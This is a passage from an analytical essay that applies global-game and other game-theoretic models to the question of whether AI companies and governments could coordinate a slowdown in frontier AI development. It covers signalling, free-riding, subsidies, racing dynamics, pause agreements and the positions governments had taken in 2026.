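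The same model could describe a powerful company that wants frontier development to continue at full speed. It might cut its prices so that any rival that paused would lose more customers. The cut wouldn't be worth the expense if θ were very low, because the slowdown would be too hard to prevent, or if θ were very high, because few developers would slow down anyway. A price cut therefore reveals that θ is in between, which rivals can take either as a reason to give up on slowing down or as a sign that the company is worried.

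Angeletos and colleagues prove that both interpretations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose t is 0.4 without a price cut, private signals have normal noise of 0.05, and the cut costs the company 0.3 on the same scale as θ.

| | Rivals ignore price cuts | Rivals treat a price cut as a reason to continue |
|---|---|---|
| When the company cuts prices | Never | When θ is between 0.30 and 0.37 |
| When the slowdown works | When θ is below 0.60 | When θ is below 0.30 |

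At a required share of 0.5, the slowdown works in one equilibrium and fails in the other, even though the company leaves its prices alone in both. Different price cuts support other equilibria, in which the slowdown works up to some value of θ, and that value can be anywhere between 0 and 0.60. More than one outcome remains possible even if rivals see the price cut only with private errors. If the company had no choice about its prices, the equilibrium would be unique again, as in the benchmark. There are multiple equilibria because the game combines a coordination problem with a move that conveys information.

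*The Signaling Role of Leaders* avoids multiple equilibria of this kind when followers are poorly informed, partly because its leader and followers share the same goal. Whether a leader's public move settles the outcome or leaves several outcomes possible therefore depends a lot on what rivals believe about the leader's motives.

Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, works through an example of such a conflict. When the small players have fairly imprecise information, the ability to signal helps the policymaker if the status quo is strong but hurts the policymaker if it is weak. A company that opposes a slowdown might likewise benefit from publicly trying to prevent one when the warning signs are weak, and suffer from doing so when they are strong.

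A pause can also be ambiguous. A company might announce one because a training run failed, because it lacks chips or money, or because it needs to repair its security. Rivals would then naturally see the pause as a sign of weakness and as little evidence of a wider danger. Suppose they initially put the probability of serious danger at one half, and they know that the company will pause if the danger is serious. If the company would never pause otherwise, its pause proves that the danger is serious. If there is an even chance that it would pause even without serious danger, the probability rises only to two thirds. If it would certainly pause either way, the probability stays at one half.

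A pause that gives no evidence of danger can still help, because the company's capacity counts toward the required share. The poorly informed leader above is an example, with θ* at 0.72 instead of 0.60. If a company can't afford to resume, others may find it easier to rely on it staying paused. But its weakness may also tempt rivals to overtake it, and these models leave out that incentive.

Rivals have a different reason to distrust a company that is ahead, because a pause by everyone would preserve its lead. It therefore has a reason to call for one even if it thinks the danger is slight. Rivals that suspect this motive will give little weight to its warnings, even if they are sincere.

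Economists have studied this problem in ordinary teams. Benjamin Hermalin's *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998), which Kyriazis and Lou credit with pioneering the field, considers a leader who knows better than the rest of the team how much the team's effort will achieve. The leader benefits when others work harder and so has a reason to exaggerate, which gives the team a reason to ignore what the leader says. The leader is more convincing when the team first sees the leader working hard, because that effort would be wasted if the project weren't worthwhile.

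For an AI company, this means the company must lose more by pausing than it could gain by misleading its rivals. Suppose a slowdown that averts a real danger is worth 1 to the leading company, keeping its lead is worth another 0.3 whether or not the danger is real, and its rivals will follow if it pauses. If it loses 0.2 by pausing, it still gains 0.1 overall from a false alarm, so its rivals have good reason to doubt it. If it loses 0.5 by pausing, a false alarm would leave it 0.2 worse off, but it would still gain 0.8 overall when the danger is real, so rivals can take its pause as sincere. A company loses almost nothing by making a public statement, so rivals have reason to doubt the statement if the company could gain even slightly by misleading them.

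A leader that loses little by slowing is therefore more willing to go first, but its example is less convincing. For instance, a pause right after a major release may persuade few rivals because the leader loses little by it. The leader could make its pause more convincing by reducing what it gains from a false alarm, such as by giving rivals time to catch up before a common pause takes effect. In the numerical example, if keeping its lead were worth only 0.1, even the pause that loses it 0.2 would be convincing.

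## Unequal costs, free-riding and followers that keep racing

So far we have assumed that all small developers have the same cost of slowing, t, which is the ratio of what a developer loses by slowing to what it gains from a slowdown that works. In practice, t probably differs a lot between companies. A company that sells only AI models loses more by slowing than one that also runs a search engine, and a company that takes the danger seriously gains more from a slowdown that works.

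Suppose the small developers form several groups. Group g holds a share w_g of frontier capacity and has a cost t_g. By the same reasoning as for groups with different precision, a share 1 − t_g of each group slows when the true state is θ*. Together, the groups must supply exactly θ*, so

θ* = Σ w_g(1 − t_g) = 1 − Σ w_g t_g

The critical state θ* is 1 minus the size-weighted average cost. If willing developers with 40% of capacity have a cost of 0.2 and reluctant developers with the other 60% have a cost of 0.7, the average cost and θ* are both 0.5. θ* would be 0.8 if all developers were willing and 0.3 if all were reluctant. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.05, the willing group slows at signals up to 0.54 and the reluctant group at signals up to 0.47. This gap closes as the noise vanishes.

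Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, derive the same formula for groups whose errors may follow different distributions. They prove that the size-weighted average of the marginal developers' beliefs about what share of capacity will slow always makes every share equally likely. So if one group becomes more confident at its cutoff, the others must become less confident. The rule that two developers' probabilities add up to 1 is the simplest case.

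### Whose cost is worth lowering

Sákovics and Steiner use the formula to ask how a planner should divide money among players to get them to join. Let b be a group's gain from a successful slowdown and c its loss from slowing, so t = c/b. A payment of s to the group lowers its t by s/b and raises θ* by w × s/b. The planner therefore gains most by paying groups with a high ratio of capacity to benefit, w/b.

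| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frontier capacity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain from a slowdown that works | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Loss from slowing | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| θ* without payments | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| θ* if this group receives $1 billion | 0.55 | 0.625 |

The cheapest scheme covers the whole loss of the groups with the highest ratios, part of the loss of one more group, and nothing for the rest. Sákovics and Steiner point out that if the planner instead pays developers that are already close to slowing, the unpaid developers may be the ones that care little about what others do. Developers with a lot to gain from success respond strongly when others slow, so the planner can rely on them to follow without payment.

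Shopping malls work this way. Department stores get large rent discounts because they attract customers for the other shops, while their own sales depend little on their neighbours. The AI equivalent would be a company with a lot of capacity and little interest in whether the slowdown works. Paying such a company rather than the most worried ones would give companies a reason to pretend that they don't care. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the planner knows each company's b. It also assumes that every player is small, so it doesn't give a payment for a company that can change the outcome alone.

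Heijmans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a finite number of unequal players, because his scheme pays all of them part of their cost. Suppose a slowdown needs k of N developers. By his general formula, each one receives

s = c − b × (N − k + 1)/N

The fraction is the marginal developer's chance of success from the formula for equal developers. With four of five needed, the payments bring every developer's cost of slowing to exactly 0.4. (The formula that Heijmans prints for this special case leaves out the player's own participation, which contradicts his two-player example.)

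The schemes are easiest to compare in a case where two developers must both slow down. Each has t = 0.7, but developer 2 has twice as much at stake as developer 1.

| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a slowdown that works | 1.0 | 2.0 | |
| Loss from slowing | 0.7 | 1.4 | |
| Payment under Heijmans's scheme | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Payment under Sákovics and Steiner's | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

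Both schemes lower t₁ + t₂ to 1, the point at which both developers begin to slow. Heijmans's scheme costs more because it requires both developers to switch at exactly the same signal, which achieves little when signals are very precise.

Heijmans attributes the difference to what the planner knows. In Sákovics and Steiner's model, success is always worth having. Heijmans's planner commits to payments before knowing whether joint action is worthwhile, and excessive payments can make everyone act when they shouldn't. This concern applies to AI, since a company that is repaid its whole loss will slow down even if the danger turns out to be slight.

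### When everyone benefits from a slowdown

The payoffs so far give nothing to a developer that continues while a slowdown succeeds. This assumption fits a currency attack, where only the traders who sold the currency profit from its collapse. It fits AI less well, because a slowdown that prevents a catastrophe prevents it for everyone, including the developer that continued.

Suppose a developer that continues still receives a fraction φ of the benefit. What it gains by joining a successful slowdown is then 1 − φ instead of 1. Sákovics and Steiner note that their model can accommodate free-riding in this way. A small developer now needs a probability of success of t/(1 − φ), so

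θ* = 1 − t/(1 − φ)

| Fraction of the benefit that goes to everyone, φ | θ* when t = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 or more | 0 |

Small developers coordinate on slowing down only if governments, customers or investors reward the companies that slowed. If all companies share the whole benefit whether or not they slow, a small developer never slows, because its own choice changes only its costs.

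A large developer can still have a reason to slow, because it may be pivotal. If it slows, it loses t but raises the chance of success by the probability that its own choice decides the outcome. It therefore slows when that probability is above t. With one large developer and many small ones, it gets no help, so it slows alone whenever its own share is enough, and

θ* = λ

A company with 30% of capacity raises θ* to 0.30. When only the companies that slow down benefit, the same company raises θ* to 0.72 if t = 0.4 and it is well informed.

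With two large developers, each may leave the job to the other. If either one's capacity is enough, each faces these payoffs:

| | Other developer slows | Other developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 1 − t | 1 − t |
| Developer continues | 1 | 0 |

Each developer wants to slow only if the other doesn't. There are two equilibria in which one slows and the other benefits without slowing, and a third in which each slows with probability 1 − t. In the third, both continue with probability t², or 16% when t = 0.4. If it is enough for any one of N developers to slow, the chance that nobody does rises to t^(N/(N−1)), which with the same t is 25% for three developers and 32% for five.

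Stronger warning signs can therefore make a slowdown less reliable. Suppose two developers each hold half of capacity and t = 0.4. If the required share is 0.6, both must slow, so neither can free-ride. Both do slow, because their costs add up to less than 1. If the required share is 0.4, one developer is enough, and each may wait for the other.

Slowing is no longer a strategic complement here, so the uniqueness theorem of Frankel and colleagues doesn't apply. A difference in size can still settle who slows. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, only the larger developer can make the slowdown work when the required share is between 0.4 and 0.6, so it slows and its rival continues. Just below 0.4, the rival could also make the slowdown work alone, but it still expects the larger developer to slow. If the larger developer has the lower cost, this expectation extends to every required share above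 zero as noise vanishes. The larger developer slows if it thinks its rival will continue with probability at least t₁, and the rival continues if it thinks the larger one will slow with probability at least 1 − t₂. The argument needs these two thresholds to add up to less than 1, which happens exactly when t₁ is below t₂. If the larger developer has the higher cost, the argument fails and the outcome remains open.

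With more developers, at least one usually continues in equilibrium. If a slowdown needs four of five equal developers, there are five equilibria in which exactly four slow, and each developer prefers the one in which it continues. All five continuing is also an equilibrium, because a developer that slows alone achieves nothing. All five slowing is not, because any one of them could continue without ending the slowdown.

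Epoch AI's compute estimates for the five leading American developers show which of them could free-ride. If a slowdown works only when developers with at least 80% of the group's combined compute take part, it needs both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Any one of Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI could keep racing as long as the other two slowed. The slowdown needs all five only if the threshold is above 90%.

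If no company had to slow down until all had signed, each would be pivotal, and a company that signed alone would lose nothing. But each would also have a veto, and signatories would need some assurance, probably from governments, that the others were complying.

### When the most advanced developer sets the danger

In a model that adds up developers' shares of capacity, a few developers can continue without doing harm. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh instead model two firms and make the danger depend on how far the leading firm is ahead of a safety threshold, so a firm that continues can eventually undo the benefit of its rival's restraint.

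Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap grows. Disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

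Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always move at full speed, with pacing, in which the firm that is behind races until it catches up. Under pacing, the leader chooses how far to go beyond the threshold, if at all, and then waits for its rival or the threshold to catch up. Once both firms are at the threshold, they move at speed g.

A follower that races is therefore not cheating, because it adds no danger while it remains behind, and the sooner it catches up, the sooner both can move together. In one of the paper's examples, the leader starts on the threshold at 0.20, the follower starts at 0.10, and g is one half. The leader moves at half speed and the follower at full speed until they are level at 0.30. The leader gives up its advantage because it expects the follower to slow down then. If the follower were going to keep racing, the leader would get 0.3396 per unit of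 its initial profit by waiting and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it wouldn't wait.

Two comparisons determine which pattern is an equilibrium. If both firms race instead of moving with the threshold, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm's rival races anyway, the firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)α if it races too, because the rival does it the same harm either way. Fudenberg and Koh compare these amounts with an effective hazard, the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would have the same value as in the model. The numbers below are for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

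| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | An equilibrium | Level firms can't sustain it |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Above 1.0 | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

Between 0.5 and 1.0, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. Above 1.0, a leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does. The hazard therefore produces something like the extreme states that a global game needs, even if no government is ready to step in.

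Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms then give up less growth by staying at the threshold. With g = 0.9 and a constant hazard, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader prefers to race forever even under the pacing pattern, because by pausing it would give up a lot of growth and remain exposed to the existing danger for a long time. A danger that has been building for too long can therefore make a slowdown impossible in this model, whereas stronger warning signs always make one easier in the global game.

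Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a model stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed lag before release, and that only released models earn profits or create risk. A firm can then race unnoticed during the lag and build a lead that its rival can't erase. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is low, and can survive any lag if the hazard is high. At intermediate hazard levels, it survives only up to a maximum lag.

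With a discount rate of 3 and the values above, their formula gives a maximum lag of 0.09 at a constant hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. In one unit of time, a racing firm can multiply its profits about sevenfold if its rival stands still. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. Firms have a reason to cheat when their progress is hidden, even though hidden evidence about the danger helped to produce a single outcome in the global game.

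### How long a leader can pause

The follower in that model stops racing if it has good reason to. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks what happens if it keeps racing anyway. He models two countries, with the follower six months behind, which is close to the average gap between Chinese and American models. The leader has the same assumed scenario as in his model of racing labs, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. Several of the main figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

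The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. It needs much less time if it relies more on its own research.

| Follower, six months behind at the start | Months to catch a paused leader |
|---|---|
| 81% of its initial progress from diffusion (main case) | 12.0 |
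| 61% from diffusion | 9.1 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 |
| None from diffusion | 6.0 |
| None from diffusion, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 |

The last rows are probably a better guide to rivalry between American companies, which have more similar amounts of compute. Since GPT-4, their leads have also been shorter than six months.

A leader that slows without stopping can stay ahead for much longer. In the main case, it needs to keep only about 0.85% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, because at equal capability the follower's own research is 13% as fast as the leader's. But the gap shrinks to almost nothing, so the leader would have no time to respond to a surprise.

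Whether a pause makes the world safer depends heavily on what happens when the first country finishes. Gan considers one rule under which the danger from both countries ends at that point, for example because the first can stop the other's programme, and another under which each country remains dangerous until it finishes.

| Policy, with safety research continuing | Catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe if both run to completion |
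|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | – |

A 12-month joint pause is barely safer than a 12-month pause by the leader alone. The advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, while a lone leader has to restart by month 12 or lose its lead. Most of the benefit of a pause comes from the safety research the leader does during it. If the leader spends a 12-month pause serving customers instead, the chance of catastrophe under the first rule is 71%.

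Slowing the leader at the wrong time can increase the danger. If the follower is ignored, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the chance that the leader's development causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. When the follower is racing, the ceiling raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it delays the leader mostly near the end and gives the follower time to catch up when both systems are at their most dangerous.

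A joint pause has its own time limit. Because computing power keeps growing, a country that secretly resumed would catch up faster the longer it had waited. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Without monitoring, Gan's two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would resume. Inspections can deter this if they are likely enough to find a secret programme while there is still time to respond, but the necessary inspections become more expensive as that time shrinks. In Gan's example, both countries are willing to pay for them until month 18.9, or until month 25.5 if they also agree to match each other's safety research, although racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

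These dates assume fairly mild risks. If racing carries the scenario's own 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that catches its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible until after about six months of safety research. At the original cost of inspections, the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. A high hazard can therefore weaken the threat that sustains the agreement, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it always helps to sustain restraint.

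### When the cost of slowing depends on rank

The models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Gan include time, catching up and the value of being ahead, which the global game leaves out. But they have only two players and no private evidence about the danger, and they often don't determine whether the players race or hold back. Gan's simulations also assume the follower's path, so the follower never reacts to the leader's restraint. The global game can select an outcome with many companies, but it gives each company a fixed t, regardless of whether that company would come out of a failed slowdown first or last.

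Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company applies as its models become more capable, makes pausing development depend on the company's rank. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

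A small change to the payoffs shows how such a concern affects coordination. Suppose a developer that slows while the slowdown fails loses an additional amount z because rivals overtake it or pull further ahead. It then needs a probability of success of

(t + z)/(1 + z)

With t = 0.4 and z = 0.4, concern about rank raises the cost of slowing from 0.40 to 0.57. In an industry of small developers, this lowers θ* from 0.60 to 0.43. For two close rivals, where slowing works only if both do it, the costs add up to 0.80 without this concern, and both slow. The concern raises the sum to 1.14, and both continue. If one of them has a large enough lead to pause without losing its place, its cost stays at 0.40, the sum is 0.97, and both slow.

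A significant lead can therefore make a joint slowdown possible, which is a reason to take it into account. But if the lead has to be over the nearest rival, a clause like Anthropic's can bind at most one company at a time, and none when the leaders are close. The clause also differs from Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, in which the leader lets its rival catch up because both will then hold back. Under the clause, a company whose rival has caught up is free to race again, so the rival has less reason to stop.

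## Governments as large players

A government can force companies to stop, which no developer can do, however large. It can also change how much companies lose by slowing down, and publish evidence that all of them see. Its interests may differ from theirs, so it may want a slowdown to succeed when they don't, or the reverse.

### Slowing every company at once

Suppose t = 0.4, one government has jurisdiction over 70% of frontier capacity, and small developers elsewhere hold the rest. If every company decides for itself, the critical state θ* is 0.60, as in the benchmark. If the government decides for all the companies under its jurisdiction, they act as one large developer with λ = 0.7. If the government is also well informed, θ* is 1 − t + λt = 0.88.

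The government's own cost of slowing, t_G, may be quite different from the companies' cost. It gains if a slowdown protects its citizens, and loses tax revenue and perhaps military advantage. This cost doesn't affect θ* when the government is far better informed than the developers. But laboratories see their own models first, so the government may well know less. Near the critical state, the developers abroad then expect it to slow with probability 1 − t_G. By the same reasoning as for a poorly informed large developer, if t and t_G add up to less than 1,

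θ* = 1 − (1 − λ)t/(1 − t_G)

When the government is poorly informed, θ* is 0.87 with t_G = 0.1, almost as high as when it is well informed, and 0.76 with t_G = 0.5. So a government with little to lose is predictable even when it knows little. A public order removes the remaining doubt about what the government will do, after which θ* is at least 0.88.

A government that decides for many companies helps most when a slowdown needs every developer to take part. If eight developers with equal costs, spread across two countries, must all slow, each developer's cost must be below 0.125. If the two governments decide instead, the limit rises to 0.5 for each government's cost, because two players can veto the slowdown instead of eight.

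### Paying, penalising and guaranteeing

A government can change developers' payoffs instead of giving orders. It can pay developers that slow down, penalise those that continue, or promise those that slow down compensation if the slowdown fails. The table compares these policies for small developers with t = 0.4. Each payment or penalty is 0.2 and, like t, is measured as a fraction of a developer's gain from a successful slowdown.

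| Policy | Chance of success a developer needs | θ* | What the government pays if the slowdown works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.60 | Nothing |
| Payment to each developer that slows | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.2 per developer |
| Penalty for each developer that continues | 0.20 | 0.80 | Nothing |
| Compensation only if the slowdown fails | 0.25 | 0.75 | Nothing |

Compensating developers for a failed slowdown has three quarters of the effect of the payment and costs the government almost nothing. When signals are very precise, developers slow together below θ* and continue together above it, so few of them slow down in an attempt that fails. But the compensation has to stay below t. If it covered the full 0.4, developers would slow even when a slowdown had no chance, and the government would have to compensate all of them.

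### Publishing what the government knows

A government could also publish its own estimate of the required share. The earlier equation for shared reports gives the effect. Suppose t = 0.4, private signals have normally distributed noise of 0.05, and the government's report has normally distributed noise of 0.2.

| Required share in the report | θ* |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 |

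The government's report is four times as noisy as each developer's own signal, but it still moves θ* a long way because developers also use it to predict what the others will do. If the true required share is 0.5 and the government mistakenly reports 0.8, a slowdown that would have worked fails. An error towards alarm can make a slowdown succeed when it would otherwise have failed. A more accurate report isn't necessarily safer, because some reports bring back multiple equilibria once the noise falls below about 0.14.

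### The International Monetary Fund as a model

Governments that borrow abroad face a similar coordination problem among their creditors. A country that could eventually repay everyone may still fall into crisis if too many creditors withdraw at once. *International Lending of Last Resort and Moral Hazard* (Corsetti, Guimaraes and Roubini, 2006) models such crises with international investors, the debtor's government and an official lender such as the International Monetary Fund. In the model, the prospect of limited support if a run begins makes more investors willing to keep lending at any given level of economic strength. The effect grows with the amount the Fund can lend and the precision of its information.

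A simplified version in the notation of the slowdown model shows the mechanism. The country survives if a share θ of its creditors stay. Each creditor that stays gains 1 − t if the country survives and loses t if it doesn't. The Fund can replace a share L of the loans, so only θ − L of the creditors need to stay. The marginal creditor considers every share of the others staying equally likely, which gives

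θ* = 1 − t + L

With t = 0.4 and L = 0.1, θ* rises from 0.60 to 0.70. If the required share is 0.65, all the creditors stay because the Fund is ready to lend, so the Fund doesn't have to lend anything.

Creditors must be able to predict whether the Fund will step in. If the Fund is far worse informed than the creditors and lends with probability q near the critical state, θ* is 1 − t + qL. With q = 0.6, this is 0.66 instead of 0.70. Support from a badly informed Fund therefore helps somewhat, whereas a poorly informed developer with 10% of capacity doesn't raise θ* at this cost. This is because the Fund adds money from outside, while the developer's capacity would otherwise have belonged to small developers, who are easier to predict.

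For AI, the nearest equivalent is a promise to complete a slowdown that falls slightly short. A government might promise to order the last tenth of frontier capacity to stop once enough companies had slowed voluntarily. The promise would raise θ* by 0.1, and the government would rarely have to give the order. It would need to treat the volunteers better than the companies it had to compel, since otherwise each company might wait to be compelled.

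The objection to official lending is moral hazard, meaning that a debtor protected from a run may neglect its finances. In the lending model of Corsetti and colleagues, support can also have the opposite effect. A debtor's government may avoid difficult reforms because a run could destroy their benefits, and support can make those reforms worthwhile again. Similarly, a company might be more willing to prepare for a slowdown, for instance by moving staff to safety research, if it expected the government to help complete one. However, creditors can assume that the Fund wants the country to survive, while foreign developers can't assume that a government whose own companies are ahead wants a slowdown to succeed.

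A government that is ready to intervene could also create the extreme state that the benchmark needs, in which a company would do better by slowing even if it did so alone. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier development on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. Governments could build the switch before agreeing on when to use it. If companies thought that governments would use it once the evidence was alarming enough, and that companies which slowed early would get better terms, the chain of reasoning in the benchmark could start.

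### A government that wants the slowdown to fail

Everything so far assumes that the large player wants coordination to succeed. If it doesn't, its effect reverses, as with the pension fund that Corsetti and colleagues describe. A government could also oppose coordination if it thought a slowdown would make it lose a technological lead.

The table uses the same government with jurisdiction over 70% of capacity, and t = 0.4 before it intervenes.

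| What the government does | θ* |
|---|---|
| Slows all its companies, with good information | 0.88 |
| Leaves them to decide for themselves | 0.60 |
| Raises their cost of slowing, and that of developers abroad, to 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Keeps all its companies racing | 0.18 |

In the last row, developers abroad must supply the whole required share from their 30% of capacity, so θ* is (1 − t)(1 − λ), or 0.18. It stays at 0.18 even if the government would join a slowdown that was certain to work without it, because joining then would not change the outcome.

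Centralising the decision is therefore risky, because it raises θ* by 0.28 if the government favours a slowdown but lowers it by 0.42 if the government is determined to prevent one. An opposed government can also discourage a slowdown more easily, by awarding contracts to companies that continue or by publishing reassuring evidence. In the earlier example, a report of 0.8 lowered θ* to 0.41, although developers that knew the government's motives would give the report less weight.

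### Temptation and fear between two states

If each of two governments can bind its own companies, the problem becomes a game between two players. When both must slow, the earlier rule applies, and they slow if their costs add up to less than 1. That rule takes the costs as given, but research on war helps explain how they depend on relative strength.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, find that unequal military strength can make peace easier to sustain when the two sides have different information. In the 2008 working-paper version, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. Lasting peace is worth V to each. A group gets F if it attacks a peaceful rival, W if both attack at once, and S if it is attacked while peaceful, where F > W > S.

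If both sides know everything, peace is possible whenever V is at least as large as F for each of them. Only the temptation to attack matters, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects to be attacked. If each side instead has a slightly different private estimate of the value of peace, the fear of being attacked matters too. Peace then survives only if V exceeds F for each side and the product of the two sides' V − F is greater than the product of their W − S. Here W − S is what a side saves by striking when it is about to be attacked.

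The table uses a simplified version of their benchmark. The groups fight over a prize worth 10, and each side loses 2 to damage from the conflict. In a surprise attack, the attacker's strength counts for 1.75 times its normal value, and the victim's counts for a quarter of its normal value.

| Relative strength | V needed if everything is common knowledge | V needed with private information |
|---|---|---|
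| 1 to 1 | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| 10 to 1 | 7.9 | 8.3 |

Inequality makes the stronger side more tempted to attack, so the values in the middle column rise. But a much stronger side has less to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker side gains little by striking first. With private information, this reduction in fear outweighs the extra temptation. If V is 9, for example, equal rivals fight, but rivals with strengths of 10 to 1 stay at peace.

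The weaker side must still be able to do enough damage to deter an attack. With overwhelming inequality, the V needed is 8 in this example, but it would be 10 if conflict did no damage. The finding supports restrained superiority, but not disarming the weaker side completely.

When everything is common knowledge, more destructive weapons on both sides always make peace easier to sustain, because they make an attack less profitable. With private information, they can make peace harder to sustain if they increase the harm of being surprised more than they reduce the gains from attacking. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons deter war while semi-automatic weapons seem to fuel it. More capable AI could have either effect, depending on whether a state that is overtaken can still respond.

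A promise of outside help can also reduce fear, even if the help comes late. Suppose that in some period after a surprise attack, the attacker would get 3 and its victim −2, while each side would get 0 if both had attacked. Outsiders could impose a settlement worth 4 to each side. Under common knowledge, the settlement would encourage attacks by raising the attacker's expected payoff. With private information, it helps preserve peace, because the attacker's payoff plus the payoff from mutual attack, minus the victim's payoff, is 3 + 0 − (−2) = 5, which is greater than 4. For AI, outsiders might promise the overtaken country access to the leading system.

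### The argument from self-interest for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint, applies a two-state model to artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses for maximum safety. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against one that pauses. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, where C can be greater than 1.

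The preprint gives formulas for two values of C: the one at which pausing together becomes an equilibrium, and the one at which it becomes the only equilibrium. Between those values, states may race or pause, depending on what they expect from each other. If each state has a slightly different private estimate of C, the risk-dominance test determines which they choose. The results below are for a winner-takes-all race in which the more capable state usually wins.

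| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | A joint pause is an equilibrium | Private estimates lead to a joint pause | A joint pause is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C above 1.6 | C above 2.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C above 2.8 | C above 3.0 | C above 4.3 |
| 95% | C above 3.9 | C above 3.9 | C above 3.9 |

Equal rivals therefore pause if they consider a catastrophe at least about three times as bad as winning is good. They race at lower ratios, even where both would do better by pausing. In the last row, the leader pauses and the laggard races if the ratio is below 3.9.

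Inequality doesn't help the states choose a joint pause here, though it does help them keep the peace in the model of war. A much weaker army gains little from a surprise attack, but a state that is behind in AI may gain a lot by racing while the leader pauses. In the second row, racing raises its chance of winning from 27% to 62%. Whether the American lead over China makes a joint slowdown easier therefore depends on whether China could overtake a paused United States.

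Two other conditions make a moratorium easier. If losing the race safely is still worth 0.3, a joint pause between equals becomes an equilibrium at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to win also helps, because racing then gives less of an advantage. The preprint argues that states increasingly see the danger as large, and cites expert statements, the safety institutes founded since 2023 and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity. This is weak evidence about C, since a government can share the concern and still value winning more. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the preprint has not undergone peer review.

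The model also treats a pause as a slower and perfectly safe way to compete, since one of the two states still wins when both pause. A real moratorium might leave nobody with superintelligence for decades. Each state in the model chooses only once, so neither can respond if the other breaks a promise to pause.

Exit terms could partly make up for that omission. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The short notice is meant to let members stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly catches up.

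A right to leave an agreement to slow can make joining it safer. Suppose two governments each lose 0.55 by slowing. Their costs add up to 1.10, which is above 1, so both continue. If a government that was slowing alone could leave after losing only half that amount, it would need a 38% chance that the other would slow, instead of 55%. The two governments' thresholds would then add up to 0.76, which is below 1, so both would slow. This assumes that neither leaves while the other is complying. If leaving is too easy, each will doubt that the other will stay, and the advantage disappears.

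### Where governments stood in autumn 2026

President Trump said in late September 2026 that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*; Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). These remarks put the American government somewhere between the second and third rows of the table on opposed governments, because it hadn't ordered companies to keep racing, but a company that slowed could expect no help from it.

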